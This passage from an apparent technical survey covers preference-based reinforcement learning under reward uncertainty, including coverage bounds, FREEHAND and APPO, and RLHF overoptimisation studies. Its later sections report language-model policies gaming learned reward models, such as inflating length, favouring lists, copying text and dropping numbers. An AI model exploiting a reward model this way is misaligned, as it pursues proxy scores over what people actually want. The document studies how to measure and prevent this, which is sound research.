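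More generally, if the agent's observations carry no information about the reward function, the proof at the start of this section applies even to policies with memory. Maximising the average return over the posterior is then the same as maximising return under the posterior's mean reward, and the posterior's spread has no effect. For reward uncertainty, the Bayesian alternative to conservatism therefore reduces to what OPRL already does when it labels transitions with the ensemble's average reward.

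The argument does apply to uncertainty about the environment. A robot sees where its actions lead even if nobody tells it how good the result is, so it can learn that a floor is slippery and adapt. NEUBAY's results are consistent with this. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, but from 43.2 to 1.3 on four AntMaze tasks. Rewards in AntMaze are sparse, so the memory was probably useful mainly because it recorded how the simulated robot moved, but no experiment tested a policy that could remember states and actions but not rewards.

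The argument for neutrality about the environment also has limits. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY did well on poor or varied recordings but was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent behaviour and narrow coverage. Small penalties made little difference to its average on the D4RL locomotion tasks, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, hopper-medium, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY still relies on uncertainty to decide when to stop an imagined trajectory. A much stricter cut-off kept the trajectories short and reduced its locomotion average to 22.5.

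An agent that will observe transitions but not rewards once deployed can treat the two uncertainties differently, with little or no penalty for uncertain transitions and a soft-robust objective for uncertain rewards. If people keep answering comparisons or correcting the agent after deployment, it can learn about the reward too, and trying something uncertain becomes worthwhile again. But people bear the consequences of failed trials, so the case for experimenting is much stronger for a vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar carpet than for a drug dose in intensive care.

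## What can be guaranteed from limited data

Planning for the worst plausible reward has a mathematical guarantee that planning for the best-fitting reward lacks. If the true reward is among the candidates and people choose as the preference model assumes, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. How useful this guarantee is depends on the coverage, which theorists measure with ratios called coverage coefficients.

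### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Suppose a learner has to choose between two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1, using recordings that include the rewards. The recordings contain action A 1,000 times and action B four times. A's reward is 1 with probability 0.7, and B's with probability 0.5. But there is a 31% chance that B's reward is 1 in at least three of its four recordings, which gives B an average of 0.75 or more. A learner that picks the action with the higher average will then almost always choose B, and more recordings of A won't help.

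A lower confidence bound avoids this by subtracting from the average payment a margin that shrinks as recordings accumulate. For n payments between 0 and 1, a standard margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.04 for A and 0.61 for B. Even if B pays all four times, its lower bound is 0.39, below A's 0.66.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a short proof that limits how much a learner can lose by choosing the action with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as A's. The learner therefore does worse than A by at most the gap between A's true value and A's lower bound, however uncertain B's value is. This cautious learner needs enough recordings only of the action it has to match (single-policy coverage), whereas a learner that chooses by average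 needs enough of every action (all-policy coverage). If B were really the better action, though, four recordings would not be enough for the cautious learner to choose it.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure single-policy coverage with a coefficient C\*. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the recordings. In the example, C\* is 1,004/1,000, or about 1, if A is the best action, and 1,004/4 = 251 if B is. They prove that choosing between actions by lower confidence bounds loses at most about √(C\*/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is now the total number of recordings. This bound is about 0.03 if A is best and 0.5 if B is. If the learner knows that the best action makes up more than half of the recordings,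 it can do better by picking the most common action, and its expected loss then falls exponentially with n.

### Why the best-fitting reward isn't enough

Comparisons make the problem with rare actions worse. Suppose B appears in only one comparison, against A, and its reward is 1 lower than A's. With β = 1, the person prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting reward function, or maximum-likelihood estimate, gives B the highest reward allowed, and the learner chooses B. A much larger dataset doesn't correct the mistake if B still appears only about once.

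Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features. They prove that on some problems, the policy that maximises the best-fitting reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the learner has, even though the data cover a good policy. If the policy instead maximises a pessimistic estimate of the reward, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/N) for d features and N comparisons.

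Zhu and colleagues suggest that existing offline algorithms such as CQL and IQL could provide the pessimism. This works only if the actions missing from the comparisons are also missing from the recordings, because neither algorithm is more pessimistic about a recorded action when its reward is uncertain.

### FREEHAND

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee from linear rewards to any class of reward functions, including neural networks and functions that score a whole trajectory at once. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps.

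1. Find the reward function r̂ in the class that gives the answers the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of r̂'s. These functions form the confidence set.
3. For each policy π, find the lowest value of v(π, r) − v(μ, r) over the reward functions r in the set, where μ is a reference distribution over trajectories. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

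The earlier example with three candidate rewards shows how the second step works. After one answer, the likelihoods were 0.73 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.88 for C, so A's log-likelihood is 0.19 below C's, and B's is 1.19 below C's. With ζ = 1, the set contains A and C but not B.

Like BROIL's baseline, the reference term cancels the offset of each reward function, which comparisons leave unknown. Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, both fit the answers and score three trajectories as follows, where M is the reference.

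| Trajectory | r₁ | r₂ | Lowest return | r₁ relative to M | r₂ relative to M | Lowest relative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

X's return is 1 higher than M's under both reward functions. Y could be worse than M, but it has the highest worst-case return because r₂ happens to give low numbers overall. Subtracting M's return removes this effect, so the learner picks X.

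Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference. With high probability, the chosen policy is then at least as good on average as that behaviour, even if there are very few comparisons. A policy that imitates the reference scores 0 under every reward function, so the best worst-case score is at least 0. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy's true advantage over the reference is also at least 0.

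### What the bound contains

For a target policy that the learner would like to match, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

v(target, r\*) − v(learned, r\*) ≤ c × C_r × κ × √(log(G/δ) / N)

Here r\* is the true reward function and c is a fixed constant. The other factors are as follows.

**Coverage, C_r,** measures how much larger a reward function's error can be on the target's advantage over the reference than on the recorded pairs. It is the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, of the error on that advantage to the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. If some function is off by 0.1 on the recorded pairs and by 2 on the target's advantage, C_r is at least 20.

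The **reward-class complexity, G,** is roughly the number of reward functions in the class when the class is finite. The bound depends on log G, so going from a thousand functions to a million at δ = 0.05 requires only about 70% more comparisons. For a neural network, log G typically grows with the number of weights, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a network with 177,000 weights trained on 15 answers.

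**Number of comparisons, N.** Halving the loss takes four times as many.

The **loss of information, κ,** is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible return gaps. (It is unrelated to the κ in contrastive preference learning.) The curve is flattest at large gaps, where the person almost always chooses the better segment and the answers barely change with the exact size of the gap. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the better segment is 99.3% at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6.

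| Maximum return | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The number of comparisons needed for a given loss grows with κ². If C_r is 2, log(G/δ) is 10, c is 1 and the maximum return is 5, the bound requires about 3.6 million comparisons to get within 0.5 of the target. This is far more than practical systems use, partly because the bound treats every pair as if it had the largest possible gap. The bound is more useful for showing how the required number changes than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

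The proof follows the same argument as the two-action example. The second step almost always keeps the true reward, because its likelihood is rarely far below the best. Any other reward function that remains must give nearly the same answer probabilities as the true reward on the recorded pairs. Converting similar answer probabilities into similar return gaps introduces κ, and moving from the recorded pairs to the target policy introduces C_r. As with the lower confidence bound, the bound on the learner's shortfall depends only on its uncertainty about the target policy.

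If every step can earn up to 1, the maximum return grows with the length of the episode, and κ grows exponentially with that length. Zhan and colleagues avoid this exponential growth in a version where people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages, which can stay small in long episodes. The learner estimates the advantages and takes the action with the highest one, without using a confidence set. But the comparisons have to include the full range of actions in the states that the best policy visits.

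### Linear rewards

For a reward w · φ, where φ is a trajectory's feature total, coverage has a simple formula. Let x be the difference in features between the two trajectories in a pair, Σ the average of x xᵀ over the recorded pairs, and x̄ the average difference between the target and the reference. The coefficient in the linear analysis of Zhu and colleagues, as Zhan and colleagues write it, is

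C_lin = √(x̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x̄)

Suppose 90% of the pairs differ by one unit of progress round the maze and 10% by one unit of time near a wall. A target that makes two more units of progress than the reference has C_lin = √(4/0.9), or about 2.1. A target that differs from the reference by two units of time near a wall has C_lin = √(4/0.1), or about 6.3, so it needs nine times as many comparisons. If no pair differed in time near a wall, no target that differed from the reference in that respect would have a guarantee.

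Suppose a linear reward function has weights w and the true weights are w\*. Its error on the target is (w − w\*) · x̄, which is at most C_lin times its root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. C_r, measured on those pairs, is therefore at most C_lin, so FREEHAND's bound matches the linear bound from Zhu and colleagues apart from logarithmic factors.

The formula also helps explain how OPRL can learn an orbit that no recording contains. If the reward depends only on progress, a complete orbit is a large amount of progress, which the comparisons already measure. An orbit with 10 more units of progress than the reference has a C_lin of about 10.5. If the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory, comparisons of other trajectories would give no information about the orbit.

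### When covering single steps is not enough

When the learner sees the reward for every step, it is enough for the recordings to include each state and action that the target policy uses, even if these come from different trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough when the learner sees only comparisons of whole trajectories. In their simplest example, only the last two actions matter, and each is either left or right. One reward function gives 1 for each left and 0 for each right, and the other does the reverse.

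| Last two actions | In the recordings | Return if left is good | Return if right is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | No | 2 | 0 |
| Left, right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | No | 0 | 2 |

The recordings include each action at each step, but every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both reward functions. The person comparing them therefore chooses at random, and no number of answers can show which reward function is correct. Any policy's losses under the two reward functions add up to 2, so its loss is at least 1 under one of them. Seeing a single reward would identify the correct function, as would comparing segments that contain only the last step. This is a good reason to cut recordings into short segments, as OPRL does.

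Coverage of whole trajectories can be far worse than coverage of single steps. Suppose the target policy takes the same action at each of H steps, while the recorded policy independently takes that action with probability 1/C at each step. The step ratio is C, but a recorded trajectory matches the target's with probability only 1/C^H, so the trajectory ratio is C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, the trajectory ratio is about one million. Zhan and colleagues state the same gap as a proposition, though their proof uses a more extreme case in which the target's trajectory never appears and the ratio is infinite.

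When the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, provably no algorithm can guarantee a loss much smaller than √(C_tr/N) if the trajectory ratio C_tr and the number of comparisons N are both large. FREEHAND's bound depends on C_tr and N in nearly the same way, so a better algorithm couldn't improve much on that dependence. The learner needs either better data or a more restricted class of rewards, such as rewards linear in a few features.

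When transitions are unknown, FREEHAND can keep a confidence set of transition models alongside the reward functions and plan for the worst combination. Learning the transitions requires less data coverage than learning the rewards, since each recorded transition shows where one action led and covering single steps is therefore enough.

### Making the planning step practical

FREEHAND's third step is very hard to compute. For every policy, the program has to search a neural network's weights for the least favourable reward function that still explains the answers. It must also search over policies, which may depend on the whole history, and unknown transitions add a third search inside the other two. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the likelihood limit with a penalty and alternates small updates to the policy and the reward. But these updates use fresh trajectories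 from the current policy, so a fully offline learner would need a good model of the environment. Sim-OPRL also has a sample bound, but its theoretical version relies on the widths of similar confidence sets.

APPO, the adversarial method introduced in the previous section, avoids both the confidence set and the new trajectories. Kang and Oh use the fact that a policy's advantage over the recorded policy equals a sum, over the steps of an episode, of

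average over recorded states of [Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action)]

where Q is the policy's own value function. This requires only recorded states, and ordinary gradient descent can handle the adversary's search over value functions.

The guarantee assumes that the learner's classes contain the true reward, the true transitions and the value functions, that the value functions are bounded, and that C_tr is finite for the best policy. To halve the loss, APPO and FREEHAND both need four times as many comparisons, but APPO needs 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, while FREEHAND needs only four times as many. Kang and Oh describe the number of comparisons as matching FREEHAND's, but APPO's number grows with the square of the trajectory ratio C_tr and FREEHAND's grows at most linearly with it, which is a big difference when the ratio is a million. The proof also requires the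 weight of the penalty on the adversary to exceed C_tr, which an offline learner doesn't know.

The experiments tested a simplified version of APPO on recordings from half-trained agents on eight robot-arm tasks. These tasks were chosen because agents can't learn them from random or constant rewards. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward. The table gives success rates with 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, averaged over five runs.

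| Task | True reward, IQL | Learned reward, IQL | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 88.3 | 8.5 | 59.0 |
| Button press over a wall | 56.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
| Box closing | 93.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Dial turning | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Drawer opening | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Lever pulling | 98.5 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| Sweeping | 98.3 | 87.5 | 17.4 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 78.8 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
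| Average | 86.1 | 50.8 | 56.1 |

APPO's higher average comes entirely from the two button tasks. Without them, APPO averaged 54.5 and IQL with the learned reward averaged 66.2. On sweeping, APPO scored 26.8 with 500 comparisons and did worse with 1,000. In a smaller test on recordings that included expert behaviour, APPO turned the dial successfully 39.2% of the time and IQL 26.1%.

These results show that an algorithm derived from the theory can compete with standard methods, but they don't test the guarantee, because the simplified version replaces the transition model with the recorded next state and trains one policy instead of averaging the policies from every round. APPO and IQL also train their policies differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of caution about the reward. Kang and Oh used the same strength of caution on every task, which is a practical advantage. The algorithm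 worked over a wide range of strengths, although tuning improved the results.

### Confidence sets and posteriors

A confidence set divides reward functions into those that remain plausible and those that don't, while a posterior gives each one a probability. In the three-candidate example, FREEHAND with ζ = 1 treats A and C equally and excludes B. The posterior assigns probabilities of 0.39 to A, 0.47 to C and 0.14 to B. If B gives the lowest return, CVaR at α = 0.9 depends entirely on B. Raising ζ to 1.2 adds B to the set, and B can then determine the worst case on its own, despite being the least likely candidate.

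The guarantees of the two methods also differ. FREEHAND's guarantee holds for any true reward function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ over possible datasets, and needs no prior. A posterior's probabilities are correct on average over reward functions drawn from the prior, so they can be inaccurate for a particular person whose reward function the prior made unlikely. Where comparisons are missing, the confidence set is as wide as the class allows, and the posterior is about as wide as the prior.

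An ensemble doesn't inherit FREEHAND's guarantee, because a few trained networks can easily miss the least favourable reward function in the confidence set.

Even a small confidence set may not be enough to choose a good policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove this for learners that observe the rewards and estimate the optimal value function. Their example has only four candidate value functions, and the recordings cover the best policy well. Only one of the two opening actions leads to states where the recordings show the best final action. All four functions give the same value to the states reached by either opening action, so narrowing down the candidates doesn't show which one is safe. If the two actions yield almost the same reward, the number of recordings needed to find out can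 grow with the number of states. FREEHAND avoids this particular difficulty because it is either given the transitions or models them.

### What the bounds leave out

Every bound here for learning from comparisons assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class. If it doesn't, as in the earlier motor-noise example, extra comparisons shrink the confidence set around the wrong functions. The worst case over that set then appears to keep improving, even though the policy's true performance may not.

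The bounds also assume that answers are independent and that their probabilities depend on the return gap through a known curve. Random mistakes that fit the curve only slow learning, but a consistent bias can remove the true reward from the set. In the earlier example of a person who judges by regret, each answer lowers the true reward's log-likelihood by 0.67 relative to the false one, so with ζ = 5 the set excludes the true reward after eight answers. Pooling people with opposite tastes also violates the assumption about the curve.

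The proofs for FREEHAND and APPO also assume that the compared pairs are drawn independently from fixed distributions. OPRL chooses later questions based on earlier answers, so these theorems don't directly apply to it, even if its questions are more informative.

A learner usually can't check its coverage, because C_r depends on the unknown true reward. With linear features, however, a program can calculate C_lin, which doesn't depend on the true reward, from the compared pairs and an estimate of the proposed policy's feature totals. A high value would be a reason to ask more questions before using the policy.

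Finally, the guarantees apply to average return under the conditions in which the data was recorded. If a robot's motors wear out or it moves to a building with different floors, the same actions will lead to different states. A policy that the data covered well under the original conditions may then spend most of its time in situations that nobody compared.

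## Reward uncertainty in language model training

Developers also use comparisons to train chatbots. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to thousands of these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the source of much of the experimental evidence on whether knowing the spread of plausible rewards makes a policy more robust.

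As in offline control, the comparisons are usually fixed before policy training begins. The main difference is that the effect of each action is known, because the state is the text so far and an action adds a word or part of a word to it. Hahami and colleagues point out that only the reward is uncertain in this setting. The learner can generate any number of responses and score each one with every member of an ensemble, so it avoids the main obstacle to an offline version of PG-BROIL.

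A maze robot trained with IQL mostly repeats recorded actions, but a language model can write text unlike anything in the comparisons, and the reward model will still score it.

The unknown constant in the rewards is also harder to handle. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to that prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) note that each ensemble member can therefore have a different constant for every prompt, which makes the minimum or median across members meaningless. They align the members with the same penalty on summed rewards that *RewardUQ* uses.

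### The standard objective

Most RLHF systems train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − ρ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is the reward for the whole response. The reference model π_ref is usually the language model as it was before this stage, after training to imitate good responses. The coefficient ρ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy under this objective is

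π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / ρ)

This is the formula behind AWR, with the reference model in place of the recorded behaviour and ρ in place of T. Errors in the reward therefore have the same exponential effect. At ρ = 0.1, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The penalty limits every departure from the reference model in the same way, whether or not the comparisons support the reward that led to it. Methods that use reward uncertainty are meant to limit only the departures that lack this support.

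Nearly all the experiments use two methods to optimise the reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, using freshly generated responses. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence of the returned responses' distribution from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64.

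### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Overoptimisation means raising the learned reward until true performance stops improving or falls. Measuring it with people would take very many judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

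The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(f − g d)
- reinforcement learning: d(f − g log d)

The constants f and g depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = f/(2g), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

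Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, whereas 15 comparisons were enough to learn a useful reward in the small maze. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

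The gold test makes large experiments affordable, but it simplifies the problem. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so the gold model's judgments may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than a person's. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a policy that writes long answers counts as a success.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy so that ρ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] acts as the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in such methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so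 the curve's exact shape is uncertain. No established rule describes how the curve changes with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't identify an explicit law for its effect.

### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold test to see whether ensembles would help. Their policy had 1.4 billion weights, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. They trained the proxies on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, both with correct labels and with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. They compared single proxies with ensembles of five, whose scores they combined by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

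With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-weight proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single proxy by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. No overoptimisation occurred up to n = 12,500 with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (ρ = 0.01) eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, this required a penalty 20 times as strong (ρ = 0.2), and the final gold score was lower as a result. The cautious rules also helped with larger proxies and with different amounts of data.

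With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but rose only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. The policy that maximised the mean had moved towards responses on which the proxies disagreed, which may explain why caution helped.

The right size for the penalty is less clear. Hahami and colleagues propose setting η, the strength of entropic caution, equal to ρ, which makes the variance coefficient 1/(2ρ). At ρ = 0.01 the coefficient is 50, which is 500 times the value Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that η and ρ have different roles and need not be equal. Setting them equal would be reasonable only if the ensemble's variance were accurate.

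The reversed labels were also an easy kind of noise for an ensemble to handle, because Coste and colleagues reversed them at random. People make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and they may share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, that every reward model in the ensemble would learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, writing news summaries that agree with their source, they used labels on individual examples. They also made their ensembles more diverse than those of Coste and colleagues, who had fine-tuned the same pre-trained model several times. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one five times per task,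 which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of which responses a policy will learn to write.

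Ensembles improved the results, and more so when their members came from different pre-training runs. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, with a much larger reward model as the judge, a single reward model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pre-training and 90% for one with separate pre-training. When a different language model, PaLM 2, was the judge, separate pre-training was significantly better on the Reddit task but not on the assistant task.

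Unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the mean was usually as good as the cautious rules, and the minimum was worse overall. The random label noise in that experiment may explain part of the difference, since the minimum can't correct errors that all the members share.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of that kind:

- About 8% of the responses in the assistant data were lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected responses. After training with the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time.
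- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the post. People had only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contradict the source but also less informative.

The ensemble failed most clearly on lists. The comparisons contained no evidence that people liked them, so a good posterior should have left their value uncertain, but the ensemble's members agreed in scoring lists higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results mathematically. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best under the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, or the one that is best under the biased average if the members share a bias.

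Using PaLM 2 as the judge also revealed more overoptimisation than using the large reward model, which had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble and probably shared some of its errors.

### AdvPO: uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble of large reward models takes up a lot of memory during policy training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. Let φ be the features that the last layer receives for a response. The uncertainty is

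b √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ)

where b sets the confidence level and M is the sum of φφᵀ over every response in the comparisons, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The uncertainty is low for features that were common in the comparisons and high for unusual ones. The program inverts M once in advance, so each new response needs very little extra computation. The mathematical justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

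This resembles the linear coverage coefficient C_lin, but M counts individual responses instead of the differences within each pair. Suppose 100 comparisons each involve one response with features (1, 1) and one with features (1, −1). The first feature never differs within a pair, so the answers give no information about its value. But with 1 added to the diagonal, M's entry for that feature is 201, and the estimated uncertainty about an increase of 4 is 4b/√201 ≈ 0.28b. If M used differences, the entry would be 1 and the uncertainty would be 4b, about 14 times as large. The estimate can therefore be too low for a feature that is common in the data but never differs within a pair.

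Their training method, AdvPO, is a game against an adversary that chooses the last-layer weights. The adversary must stay within a confidence region around the fitted weights ŵ, and it tries to lower the policy's advantage over a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If x̄ is the average feature difference between the policy's responses and the reference responses, the adversary's best choice leaves the policy with an advantage of

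ŵ · x̄ − b √(x̄ᵀ M⁻¹ x̄)

The policy maximises this value minus the usual KL penalty. Because x̄ is an average, AdvPO applies pessimism to the policy as a whole, as PG-BROIL does, and so avoids the excess pessimism of penalising each response separately.

Zhang and colleagues first ran a gold test on two datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit posts to summarise. The gold model had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy and policy had 7 billion each. The estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew, and AdvPO reduced overoptimisation on both datasets. The uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well on the Reddit data, and using five models didn't help.

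They then trained on human comparisons and judged the resulting policies with GPT-4 and human labelling. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against four alternatives. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with the 3B ensemble and a penalty | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
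| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The second row is the best test of caution, because both methods use reference responses and only AdvPO has an adversary. On summaries, AdvPO leads ordinary PPO by 57 points but leads PPO with reference responses by 16, so the references account for much of the improvement. With a fixed reward model, subtracting the reward of a reference response doesn't change which policy is best, so the references probably help ordinary PPO by making training more stable. The comparison with the ensemble gives each method similar memory, so it doesn't test an ensemble of reward models as large as AdvPO's.

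### Caution inside the reward model

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from combining several reward models towards changing what a single one learns. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove features that don't help predict people's choices. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector s, then computes the reward from s. Training maximises

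log P(person's choice) − weight × KL(distribution of s‖standard Gaussian)

summing the KL term over both responses. Keeping any detail about a response in s increases the KL term, so the model retains a detail only if it improves the prediction enough. The Bayesian non-negative reward model described earlier has a similar aim. Compression can't remove a misleading feature that does predict the recorded choices, such as length in data where the better answers happen to be longer.

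Miao and colleagues observed that responses that exploited the reward model had unusual values of s. They therefore subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward:

√((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m))

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of s for responses from the starting policy. The distance is large when s is far from m in a direction in which the starting policy's responses vary little. Miao and colleagues show that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space. The connection shows in the penalty's resemblance to AdvPO's uncertainty estimate. However, AdvPO measures how unusual a response is compared with the responses people judged, while InfoRM compares it with the starting policy's responses. If people have judged many responses of a kind that the starting policy rarely writes, InfoRM will penalise that kind even though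 there is good evidence about its reward.

The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, with GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts that test helpfulness, a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 50.9% of comparisons against one trained with the mean of an ensemble and lost 13.6%. The corresponding Qwen2.5 policy won 38.1% and lost 19.9%.

The penalty was especially useful on prompts that test harmlessness. Adding it to a Qwen2.5 policy trained with InfoRM raised the win rate from 29.7% to 33.9% and lowered the loss rate from 37.8% to 27.1% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The gains over ensembles were consistent across four models, which makes the evidence broader than that of most single-model studies. However, GPT-4 both identified the responses that exploited the reward model and judged the final policies,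 so a bias in GPT-4 could have affected both results.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps.

1. Generate 64 responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest reward.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the selected response's reward relative to that of a reference response.
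3. In the same update, keep the reward model's predictions close to the human comparisons.

An overrated response loses reward unless the comparisons support its score. The policy then trains on the finished reward model. The next table shows how often summaries from a policy with 1 billion weights were judged better than human summaries by a larger language model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | KL divergence | Without KL penalty | KL divergence |
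|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, pessimism prevented an almost complete collapse. But the best result with the pessimistic model, 40.8%, was about the same as the 40.2% that an ordinary reward model reached with a KL penalty. When the two policies were compared directly, the pessimistic one won 57.2% of the time. PET did better on a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, where the model that labelled the comparisons also measured success. It scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO.

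Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only policies that choose the best of n responses. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the starting policy, while the PPO policy in the table reached 114. The PPO policy's good performance at that distance is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

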